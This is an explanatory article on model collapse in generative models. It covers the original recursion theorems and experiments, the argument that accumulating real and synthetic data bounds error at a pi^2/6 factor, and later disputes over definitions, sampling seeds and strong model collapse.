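# "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?": the argument that accumulating data prevents collapse

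## Why training on model output was expected to ruin later models

In model collapse, generative models get worse over successive generations as developers train new models on the output of old ones. A generative model, such as the large language model GPT-4, learns the statistical patterns in text, images or other data and produces new examples of the same kind. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, preprint, May 2023) introduced the term, and *Nature* published a revised version in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, April 2024) had already replied to the preprint, arguing that error stays bounded if developers add model output to the original data instead of discarding the original data.

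Developers train a model on real data, the original data set. They then sample synthetic data from that model, train a second model on the samples, and repeat the process. Each round of training and sampling is a generation. Researchers judge the later models by their test error, the error on real data held back from training.

This loop can form without anyone intending it. Developers train language models largely on text scraped from the web, and they use more of it over time. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for its third. People also post model output to the web, so a developer who scrapes the web again a few years later will collect some of that output, usually with no label to distinguish it from human writing. Shumailov and colleagues asked what happens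 to successive versions of GPT once most of their training text comes from earlier versions.

### Early collapse, late collapse and three sources of error

The predicted collapse has two stages. In early model collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, the rare items in the data. This can be hard to notice because an average over all the test data gives rare items little weight. In late model collapse, the models converge on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variance.

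Shumailov and colleagues trace both stages to three kinds of error that compound from one generation to the next. The main one is statistical approximation error: a finite sample never reproduces the distribution behind it exactly, and some information can drop out at every resampling. Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too limited to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data that form two separate clumps. Functional approximation error comes from imperfect learning, for instance from biases in the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters or from a poor choice of training objective. (The 2023 preprint named only two sources and had no separate entry for the learning procedure.)

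Limited expressiveness does not compound by itself. Once the single bell curve has replaced the two clumps, its samples form a single clump, which the next bell curve can fit perfectly. Sampling error does accumulate, because every generation draws a new finite sample and so adds a new error. The theoretical case therefore holds even for a model that learns its training data perfectly.

### How rare items disappear

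In the simplest demonstration, the model is a table of word frequencies. It records how often each word occurs in a data set of M words, then generates M new words at those frequencies. A word with probability 1/M is expected to occur once per data set. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/M, so all M draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^M, which for large M is close to 1/e, or 37%. A word expected to occur five times is missing less than 1% of the time.

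The loss is serious because it is permanent when each generation trains only on the latest model's output, a regime that later authors call "replace". If the word is absent from the sample, the next table assigns it probability zero, and no later generation can bring it back. The surviving words share its probability, some of them eventually disappear too, and the process can stop only when a single word remains. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a word's chance of being the last survivor equals its share of the original data. A word that makes up 1% of the real text therefore has a 99% chance of eventual extinction. They add that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups and to the understanding of complex systems, so a model could keep a respectable average score and still fail on these important cases.

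### The Gaussian theorem

A second demonstration replaces the table with a Gaussian, a bell curve defined by its mean μ and variance σ². Each generation draws M samples from the current curve and uses the standard unbiased formulas to estimate the curve's mean and variance. Those estimates define the next curve.

The mean wanders. A sample mean misses the mean of its parent curve by a random amount whose expected square is the parent's variance divided by M. These misses are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up, and because the variance formula is unbiased, the expected variance stays at σ² throughout. After n generations the expected squared drift of the mean is therefore

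nσ²/M.

With a thousand samples per generation, the expected squared drift reaches the original variance after a thousand generations. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to a random walk. In the preprint, they also calculate that the sample size would have to grow faster than linearly from one generation to the next to keep the expected distance finite when new data replaces old.

The variance goes to zero with probability one, even though its expected value never changes. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly one, but the product of these factors tends to shrink. For example, a factor of 0.5 followed by a factor of 1.5 leaves 0.75 of the original variance. On average, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/M per generation.

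The theorem in the *Nature* article puts both facts together for any number of dimensions. The original data need not be Gaussian. They need only have some spread, and the sample size has to stay fixed. As the number of generations increases, the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original distribution then tends to infinity, while the fitted variance tends to zero almost surely. (The distance in question is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.)

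The distance becomes infinite only as an average over runs. In each run, the mean takes smaller and smaller steps as the curve narrows, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that it always settles at a finite value. The average grows without limit because of increasingly rare runs in which the variance stays large for a long time. The usual outcome is a narrow spike in the wrong place, which is still bad enough to support the thesis.

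### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on language by fine-tuning (further training) OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic data set as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated the whole sequence five times with different random seeds.

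They measured perplexity on the real wikitext2 test data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real data. In one version of the experiment, they trained the later generations for five epochs (passes through the data) without any of the original training data. In the other, they added a random 10% of the original data to each generation's training set and trained for ten epochs.

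The models clearly got worse when no original data was kept, but the size of the loss is less clear. The article gives it as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must mean an increase of some 20 to 28 points, because the first model already had a perplexity of 34 and the vertical axis of the published graph is marked from 35 to 60. That increase would put the later models between 54 and 62. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, gives a figure of 53 for the ninth generation, based on the graph. Schaeffer and colleagues read the curve as rising, then falling back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model, or about 38 to 51, which would mean that the damage was real but had stopped growing within nine generations.

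With 10% of the original data kept, the degradation was minor. DeepLearning.AI puts the ninth generation at 37, three points above the start. This is the article's most important figure for the later debate because it suggests that a small share of real data removes most of the harm. However, the two versions also differed in the number of epochs, so the difference between them may not be due to the real data alone.

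Later generations produced more and more passages that the first model would have rated as highly probable, which fits the loss of tails. They also produced some passages that the first model would hardly ever have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation replied with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Text generators often repeat themselves like this, so Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled compared with the original run.

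The models wrote their text by five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the most likely one at the end. This favours common phrasing, so it thins out the tails of the distribution faster than random sampling would. But the prompts came from the real training text in every generation, so that text still had some influence even in the version without original data. The experiment covers only fine-tuning, because the team decided against training language models from scratch, citing the carbon emissions.

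### How long collapse takes

The theorems describe what happens as the number of generations goes to infinity, but developers will train a finite number of models. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this objection to the frequency-table model. They state that the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to D × H, where D is the number of samples per generation and H is the Shannon entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads over its outcomes. For N equally likely outcomes, this product is D log N. Given an estimated quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

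The formula overstates the time when there are many outcomes. The frequency-table process is the same as the Wright–Fisher model in population genetics, in which a population of fixed size replaces itself each generation by random copying; *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws on the same model. To find the limit, trace each item in the current data set back to the item that it copies, and so on to the start. Two items share a parent with probability 1/M. Where there are j separate lines of descent there are j(j − 1)/2 pairs that could merge, so the next merger takes about 2M/(j(j − 1)) generations. Adding up these waits from j = 2 gives

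M × (1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + …) = 2M.

Once every item descends from a single original item, only one outcome remains. The expected time to total collapse therefore cannot be much more than twice the sample size, however many outcomes there were at the start. The rates agree with those that Tran, Hofrichter and Jost (2012) derive for the loss of gene variants in *A general solution of the Wright-Fisher model of random genetic drift*. With two outcomes, the entropy formula is correct, with a constant of two. With 50,000 equally likely outcomes, it gives about 10.8 times the sample size, more than five times the cap. In this model the time cannot keep growing with the number of outcomes, although Schaeffer and colleagues report that simulations from uniform starts confirmed their formula.

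The correction hardly touches their argument, because two quadrillion generations is as safely out of reach as ten quadrillion. But the argument is about total collapse, and the tails go much sooner. Suresh and colleagues show that the time for a word to vanish is roughly proportional to the number of times that it occurred in the original data. Their recursion gives the following chances of loss under replacement, for a large data set:

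| Occurrences in the real data | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues checked their bounds on Wikitext-2 with n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences. Each generation produced a million tokens. The bounds tracked the share of the vocabulary that survived. Suresh and colleagues find the results reassuring because common words last a very long time. The first row of the table is the relevant one for anyone worried about rare facts or minority dialects.

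These timescales also do not carry over directly to neural networks. Sampling is the only source of error in the frequency table, whereas OPT-125m got visibly worse within nine generations, a tiny number compared with the size of its training set. Imperfect learning and beam search presumably caused much of that decline.

### The assumption that old data disappear

All of the theory above assumes replacement. Shumailov and colleagues begin with a more general scheme in which each new data set mixes the newest model's output, data from the previous generation and original data in proportions α, β and γ. For the theorems, they set β and γ to zero. The article as first printed set α and γ to zero, which would have left out the newest model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected the error in *Author Correction* in March 2025.

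Yet their opening diagram shows data accumulating, which the theorems do not cover. In the caption, they describe adding each step's data to the data from the step before and training the next model on the combination, and they write that this "depicts what happens in real life with the Internet".

In the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues took a first look at that case by simulating a one-dimensional Gaussian with every generation's data kept in a pool. The estimated parameters fluctuated considerably when they fitted each new curve to a fixed-size sample from the pool, but the fluctuations shrank as the data grew when they used the whole pool. They concluded that the changes were "inevitable, although attenuated", and did not work out a theory for either version.

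Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues took up that case in April 2024, in a paper whose subtitle borrows the phrase "curse of recursion" from the title of Shumailov and colleagues' preprint. The *Nature* article came out three months later, but it was not a reply. The journal had received Shumailov and colleagues' manuscript in October 2023, and the published article does not cite the accumulation paper.

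## Why keeping the old data bounds the error

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues train each model on the real data plus all the synthetic data generated so far. If each generation adds as much synthetic data as there was real data, the tenth model trains on ten equal blocks, one real and nine synthetic. The real share at generation n is 1/n, which tends to zero, but all the real data remain in the training set.

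The researchers call this setting "in some sense, maximally pessimistic" because nobody filters or down-weights the synthetic data, and no new human data arrive. But the setting is favorable in other ways. Each model gets a larger training set than the one before, so the cost of training rises without limit, and the volume of synthetic data added per generation stays constant. The researchers claim only that test error stays below a fixed ceiling, however many generations follow. In their online summary of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they add that they do not claim synthetic data are broadly good for AI systems.

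### The proof for linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the claim for linear regression, in a framework that Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, had used to study replacement. Each real data point consists of an input x, which is a list of d random numbers, and a label

y = x·w* + ε,

where w* holds the true weights and ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T such points by least squares. To make synthetic data, it computes new labels for the same T inputs from its estimated weights, with fresh noise of the same variance.

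Since every block of data has the same inputs, the least-squares fit to n blocks is simply the average of the fits to the separate blocks. The first n − 1 blocks average to the previous estimate, ŵₙ₋₁. The labels in the newest block come from that same estimate, so its separate fit is ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ, where eₙ is the error due to the block's own noise. The average over all n blocks is therefore

ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

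The old blocks hold the estimate in place, and the new error moves it by only 1/n of its size. Applying this step repeatedly from the first fit gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

ŵₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n.

The noise in each block is independent and has mean zero, so the errors do not reinforce each other on average and their expected squares add up. Let V be the expected square of a single error. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance and at least d + 2 data points, V = σ²d/(T − d − 1). Theorem 2 follows:

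test error = V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < V × π²/6.

The infinite sum is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error can never exceed the first model's error by more than 65%. (Test error here leaves out the noise in the test labels, which no model could predict.)

When each new block of data replaces the old ones, each new error enters the estimate at full size because no old data remains to reduce its weight. The test error is then nV, as Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had shown.

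Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might by itself explain the difference. To separate the effect of sample size from that of keeping the old data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider "replace-multiple", in which generation n trains on nT points that all come from the latest model. The larger sample cuts the variance of the new error to V/n, so the test error is V × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). This grows roughly like V log n, slowly but without bound. With accumulation, the new error adds only V/n², because only the newest of the n blocks contributes fresh noise.

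Suppose that σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111. Then V = 10/100 = 0.1, and the test errors are as follows:

| Generation | Real share if data accumulate | Replace | Replace-multiple | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | 0% | no ceiling | no ceiling | 0.164 |

Under accumulation, most of the increase in error comes early. The second generation causes nearly 40% of the eventual increase, and the tenth model already has about 85% of it. The increase is also permanent, because synthetic data never reduce the error in this setting. A developer who stopped after the first generation would have the best model in the sequence.

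### Extending the bound to other models

Linear regression is a limited test of a claim about generative models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) point out in *When Models Don't Collapse* that the models in this framework only label data and do not generate new examples. The inputs stay real throughout. The noise level is also fixed, so the loss of variance that Shumailov and colleagues proved for Gaussians cannot occur.

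Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, went back to that Gaussian case and let the data accumulate. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with M samples per generation, they show that the expected variance no longer falls to zero but settles at

σ² × sin(π/√M) / (π/√M).

The expected squared drift of the mean settles at σ² minus the remaining variance. With M = 100 samples per generation, 98.4% of the variance remains and the expected squared drift is 1.6% of σ². For large M, this drift is close to π²/6 times σ²/M, where σ²/M is the expected squared error of the first estimate. The same constant, π²/6, appears in the linear regression result.

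Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, show that this is no coincidence for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions as well as logistic regression. They compare the accumulated data with an imaginary data set of the same size in which every point is real. In a large sample each estimate is very close to the truth, so the synthetic points differ only slightly from real ones, and a theorem of Lucien Le Cam converts results for the imaginary data into results for the actual data. In the large-sample limit, the variance of the estimate is n times its first value under replacement and 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² times its first value under accumulation. The same ratios apply to the expected excess in cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The model trained on accumulated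 data is therefore always at least as accurate as one trained on about 61% of the original real data.

The theorem applies to a fixed number of generations as the sample size goes to infinity. Barzilai and Shamir object that the share of real data then stays fixed too, so the theorem does not cover what happens as that share vanishes. They address this case for maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. With high probability, the final model is about as close to the truth as the first if the log-probabilities are smooth in the parameters and the sample size per generation exceeds a constant times roughly the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

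Barzilai and Shamir also show that some condition of this kind is necessary. In their counterexample, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the model may place a little probability between 2 and 3, partly in a spike that narrows extremely fast as its weight grows. After training on M real points, the model assigns a probability of order 1/M to the distant region, which is harmless. But however large M is, M samples from that model have a fixed chance of including a distant point, and the next fit then puts a sharp spike on it. The second model can therefore be badly wrong even though all the real data are still in the training set. Barzilai and Shamir call their constructions artificial and doubt that anything similar could happen without such abrupt behaviour. The counterexample still rules out a theorem that accumulation protects every model that learns well from real data.

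The remaining assumption is that every generation adds the same amount of data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some of the guarantees require synthetic data to grow no faster than linearly. This condition is unnecessary when estimating the mean of a Gaussian. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that the expected squared error never exceeds twice its first value, whatever the batch sizes. A batch of b points that brings the total to N has weight b/N, and its sampling variance is at most σ²/b in expectation, so it adds at most σ²b/N² to the expected squared error. That is less than σ² × [1/(N − b) − 1/N]. When these differences are summed over all batches, the intermediate terms cancel, so the batches together add less than the error of the original estimate. Large batches don't break the bound because their own sampling error is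 small.

Keeping the old data bounds the error, but without new real data the original error never goes away. Turgeman and Tirer show that the estimates converge to the truth only if enough new real data keep arriving. A fixed percentage of real data in each batch is enough, however small, even if nobody can tell which points are real.

### Experiments with neural networks

The main experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* use TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, which the *Nature* experiments had not done. They used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama-2 models with 12, 42 and about 125 million. Each generation wrote a new data set as large as TinyStories. A newly initialised model then made one pass through either the new stories alone or all the stories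 so far. The cross-entropy losses on held-out original stories were:

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 4, replace-multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Llama-2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama-2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama-2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

For GPT-2, these losses correspond to perplexities of 6.2 at the start and then 5.7, 10.9 and 8.8 under the three regimes. The regression model predicts this order. Replace-multiple is the most informative control because it matches the size of the accumulated data set and still makes the model clearly worse. Keeping the real data must therefore account for some of the benefit of accumulation. Under replacement, GPT-2's loss kept rising, to 2.91 by generation 10, and the 125-million-parameter Llama model was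 writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant" by generation 8.

The difference between replacing and accumulating data remained after several changes to the set-up. Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied how long they trained the first model, in case a poor first synthetic data set had caused the decline, but the results did not change qualitatively. They also lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes a model choose its most probable words far more often. By generation 4, the loss had reached 5.82 with replacement but was 1.75 with accumulation, almost the same as before.

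In the theory, the loss rises slightly under accumulation, but here it fell below its starting value. The likely reason is longer training. One pass through four blocks of data takes four times as many training steps as one pass through the original block, and the first models had not finished learning. A run on a fifth of TinyStories supports this explanation. GPT-2 started at a loss of 2.56 after one pass and reached 2.28 at generation 4 with accumulated data. Three passes through the original data alone gave 1.99, a much better result with fewer training steps. Three passes through the accumulated data lowered the loss further, to 1.87, but again took four times as many steps. The published results include no run on the original data with a matching number of steps, so they don't show that the synthetic stories taught the models anything. They do show that the synthetic stories did little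 harm alongside the originals.

The language experiments have two other limitations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data are already synthetic, with a narrow vocabulary and little of the rare material that collapse is supposed to destroy first. The accumulation runs were also short. A quarter of the training data is still original at generation 4, so the runs don't test what happens when almost none of it is.

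Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran longer sequences on other kinds of data. GeoDiff, a diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, started from 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules and went through eight generations. Its test loss stayed roughly constant when data accumulated. When new data replaced the old, the loss jumped in the first synthetic generation and then changed little, unlike the steady rise in the regression model.

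The results for images are less favourable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into a short code and reconstruct them, on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models ended up generating essentially one face. With accumulation, the test error still rose, though much more slowly. Generated faces continued to vary in major respects such as gender, but minor features such as glasses and accessories faded. The models could still reconstruct glasses and hats in test photographs, so they could still represent these features even though they generated them less often. The paper describes this as a significant slowing of collapse, which is a weaker claim than the one in its abstract, that accumulating data avoided collapse in all the experiments.

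Later experiments also gave mixed results. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instruction-following. Over ten generations, the models collapsed when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated. Dey and Donoho fitted logistic regressions to four small medical and passenger data sets for 50 generations, and the loss barely rose with accumulation. When they classified images using features learned by larger networks, the loss rose visibly, though less than under replacement. They had stopped fitting early to save computation, so their estimates were not the exact ones their theorem covers.

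### Errors that point the same way

The π²/6 bound depends on errors that average out. Many real training procedures also make systematic errors: they smooth out detail, prefer common phrases or stop before they have fitted the data fully. Suppose that each generation adds the same bias b to its random error. The recursion becomes

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + (eₙ + b)/n,

and the accumulated bias is b × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows like b log n. Its contribution to the squared error grows like (log n)², so the ceiling disappears. This is a calculation from the recursion and not a published finding.

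The growth is slow enough that it may never matter in practice. If the squared size of b is 0.001 in the worked example, the bias adds less than 0.01 to the test error by generation 10, compared with 0.1 under replacement. With accumulation, the bias would take about 12,000 generations to add as much as the first model's entire error.

The closest published results support the same conclusion. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove that biased estimation speeds up collapse, but only for training on purely synthetic data. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe find that models fitted to fewer data points than they have dimensions can shrink towards zero over generations even when the labels contain no noise, a case that Theorem 2 excludes.

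Kazdan and colleagues study kernel density estimation, which turns a data set into a smooth distribution by placing a small bump on each point. They report that the simplest version may diverge very slowly even when data accumulate, and that a careful choice of bump width prevents this. Both observations follow from how the model generates data, which is by picking an old point and adding a random offset. If the offsets have variance h², generation n raises the expected variance of the pooled data by about h²/n, and the total increase grows like h² log n unless the bumps get narrower over time.

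Bias also makes the growth rate of synthetic data important again. If the pool doubles every generation, the newest batch always makes up half of it, so the accumulated bias grows in proportion to the number of generations. This could help explain why Martínez and colleagues saw image models deteriorate quickly despite accumulation, a conflicting result that Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss. The deterioration seemed to occur only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the existing pool contained. Sampling noise alone should not have caused it, since large batches have little.

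Random errors can also act as a bias if they repeat. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found a common way this happens by accident. Text generators use random numbers to pick words, and programmers often fix the seed that produces these numbers so that others can reproduce their results. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, a single fixed seed gives every request in a batch the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeats those draws in every generation. When Liu and Han repeatedly trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on its own latest output this way, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When each request had its own seed, the share stayed above 0.99.

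Liu and Han did not test accumulation, but the regression model gives a rough idea of what repetition could do. If the same error e recurs in every generation, the test error with accumulation is V × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)², or 0.86 instead of 0.155 by generation 10 of the worked example. Liu and Han also found signs of a shared seed in the data that Kazdan and colleagues released from their largest Gemma model. In one generation, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared between 54 and 60 times each. Liu and Han do not estimate how much this affected the reported losses, so the Gemma experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary sampling than one would expect from its model sizes.

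## Disputes over definitions and realistic data

Researchers who accept the accumulation proof can still disagree about whether it rules out model collapse, because they define the term differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Many of the papers never state one, and some switch between several. Shumailov and colleagues, for example, define early and late collapse by changes in the shape of the distribution, but the growing distance in their Gaussian theorem comes from drift in the mean.

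### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues applied all eight definitions to the linear regression from the accumulation proof. The table gives their verdict on whether collapse occurs:

| Definition of collapse | Accumulate | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test error rises catastrophically | no | yes |
| 2. Test error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | yes | yes |
| 3. Test error grows without bound | no | yes |
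| 4. Variance shrinks towards zero | no | no |
| 5. The scaling law changes, so extra data help less than real data would | yes | yes |
| 6. Clusters in the real data vanish or merge | no | no |
| 7. The tails disappear | no | no |
| 8. Models produce things that the real distribution does not contain | no | no |

Both regimes get the same result under definitions 4, 6, 7 and 8 only because this regression has no variance, cluster or tail to lose. Only the other four definitions are informative here, and accumulation counts as collapse under two of them. Error under accumulation rises by up to 65%, and the extra data do not bring it back down. Papers that use the first definition often set no threshold for a catastrophic rise, so whether 65% qualifies is a matter of judgement.

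The same disagreement arose over a graph in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), where MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder". The team trained successive generations of StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces. In one version of the experiment, each generation trained on the original photographs plus images from earlier generations. The team measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data "only delays the inevitable degradation" of quality or diversity. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the graph in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and argued that a plateau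 means accumulation avoids collapse.

Both readings follow from their definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues call a sequence of models MAD if its expected distance from the real distribution grows with each generation. The error under accumulation in the regression example meets that definition because it rises in every generation, but it is also bounded, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues can say that no collapse occurs. The word "delays", however, implies that models trained on accumulated data eventually get as bad as the others, which a lasting plateau would contradict. The curves cover only a handful of generations, too few to tell a plateau from slow logarithmic growth.

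Gerstgrasser and colleagues also apply their own standard unevenly. They count the molecule model's decline under replacement as collapse, although the decline more or less levelled off after one synthetic generation.

The disagreement narrowed in 2024, when Alemohammad and a different group of co-authors accepted in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* that accumulation mitigates the decline. They still objected that no earlier method had prevented it completely without outside information, such as new real data or a verifier that selects good samples. This objection uses definition 2, and the accumulation theorem is consistent with it.

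It is harder to settle whether accumulating data preserves rare material, the tails of the distribution, because most of the proofs about accumulation concern average error. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some of this material even if average error stays under control, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. The loss of glasses from faces in the accumulation experiment on CelebA is a small example.

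### Training on a sample of the accumulated data

Full accumulation also requires developers to have enough compute to train every model on all the data so far. Kazdan and colleagues tested a regime that needs less compute, "accumulate-subsample", in which the pool of data keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. They tested it on Gaussians, kernel density estimation, linear regression, instruction-tuning of Gemma 2 and training small language models on TinyStories. In all five settings, the test loss was higher than with full accumulation but lower than when new data replaced the old, and it usually reached a plateau. In the published abstract, they describe the decline in performance as "slow and gradual rather than explosive".

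As of 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof for this regime. A short calculation gives the ceiling in the simplest case, which is estimating the mean of data with a known variance from large samples. Let V be the expected squared error of the first estimate. At generation n, the pool holds n equal blocks and the model sees a sample the size of one block. Its estimate misses the mean of the pool by a random amount with expected square V(1 − 1/n). The block that it generates then misses that estimate by a further V. But the new block makes up only 1/(n + 1) of the enlarged pool, so the two misses together add just

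V(2 − 1/n)/(n + 1)²

to the pool's expected squared error. These additions have a finite sum. With the latest model's own sampling error on top, the total tends to (π²/2 − 2)V, or about 2.93V. By generation 10 it is 2.65V, compared with 1.55V for full accumulation and 10V for replacement.

So a fixed training budget increases the error but still keeps it bounded, even though only about 1% of each model's sample is real by generation 100. The pool limits drift because a rare item that misses one sample can still appear in a later one, which is impossible when each generation's data is replaced. Like the π²/6 bound, this calculation assumes that errors average out.

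In a plain-language summary, Kazdan and colleagues conclude that collapse is unlikely to constrain future models because nobody will delete human data in bulk. Their results support this conclusion if collapse means runaway error. In the paper, they add that developers filter their data heavily.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the claim that accumulating data prevents collapse. In *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023) trained a simple diffusion model on 1,023 photographs of flowers and let the data accumulate, adding synthetic images at each step equal to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the existing training set. They report worse images by the fourth generation at all three rates, with the mildest decline at 0.5 and the worst at 2. At a rate of 1, the fourth model could not produce an acceptable flower, and doubling the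 training time did not help. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, however, describes the collapse as seeming to occur only at the highest rate.

Dilution of the real data cannot be the whole explanation, because at the lowest rate 30% of the fourth model's training images were still real, compared with 25% in the fourth generation of the TinyStories runs, where the loss did not rise. Systematic error is a more likely cause, since it builds up faster when the batches are larger. The newest batch makes up a third, a half or two thirds of the pool at the three rates, so if each round has the same bias b, three rounds add a total of b, 1.5b or 2b, which matches the order of the results. A small model trained on about a thousand images probably produces images with a large bias.

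The evidence is also thin. Martínez and colleagues judged quality by eye from sample images and called their results preliminary. In a follow-up, *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet* (2023), the same group switched to replacing the data and again saw collapse, on images of flowers and birds. They cautioned that this set-up was "very strong", because the internet will contain a mixture of images and not only the latest model's output.

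### Strong model collapse

A bounded error may still be a poor result for a developer who pays for more data and expects a better model. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask what happens to a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data as the total amount grows and the synthetic share p stays fixed.

Their basic setting is again linear regression. The real labels follow one set of weights and the synthetic labels another. The mismatch c² is the average squared difference between the labels that the two sets of weights would give, leaving out noise. With plenty of data, the fitted weights settle at the weighted average of the two sets. They therefore miss the real weights by a fraction p of the difference, and the squared error is p²c². For n examples with d inputs and noise variance σ², the test error is roughly

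σ²d/n + p²c².

Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error has a floor. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and stress that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause it. That is correct in the limit of infinite data, but the floor at 1% is only one ten-thousandth of the mismatch. If the mismatch is as large as the noise variance, the ordinary sampling error doesn't fall to the level of the floor until there are about 10,000 examples per input, compared with four when half the data is synthetic.

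The theorem requires that neither the synthetic share nor the mismatch shrinks. It also treats synthetic data as coming from a single flawed source rather than a sequence of generations. Dohmatob and colleagues tested its predictions on small neural networks that classify handwritten digits, using another network to write the synthetic labels. Improvement slowed and then stopped as data grew, unless the synthetic share was close to zero. They also trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of simple children's stories and a 124-million-parameter model's imitations of them. Even moderate amounts of imitated text slowed the improvement from extra data. They expect a plateau at larger scales, but the language experiment supports only the slowdown.

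They also find that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, because larger models fit its flaws more closely. The theory predicts that this effect can reverse once the model has more parameters than training examples. In a test on purely synthetic stories, GPT-2 models with 18 and 24 layers did better than one with 12 layers at first, but worse beyond about 30 billion training tokens.

This theorem and the accumulation theorem are compatible. In the regression example, the first-generation error is 0.1. If someone collects new real labels for the same inputs in every generation, the noise averages out across ten independent blocks, and the error after 10 generations falls to 0.1/10 = 0.01. If synthetic labels accumulate instead, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.155, even though the model has ten times as much data. The error will never exceed 0.165, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved,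 but the gap between 0.155 and 0.01 supports Dohmatob and colleagues' claim that synthetic data are not a substitute for real data.

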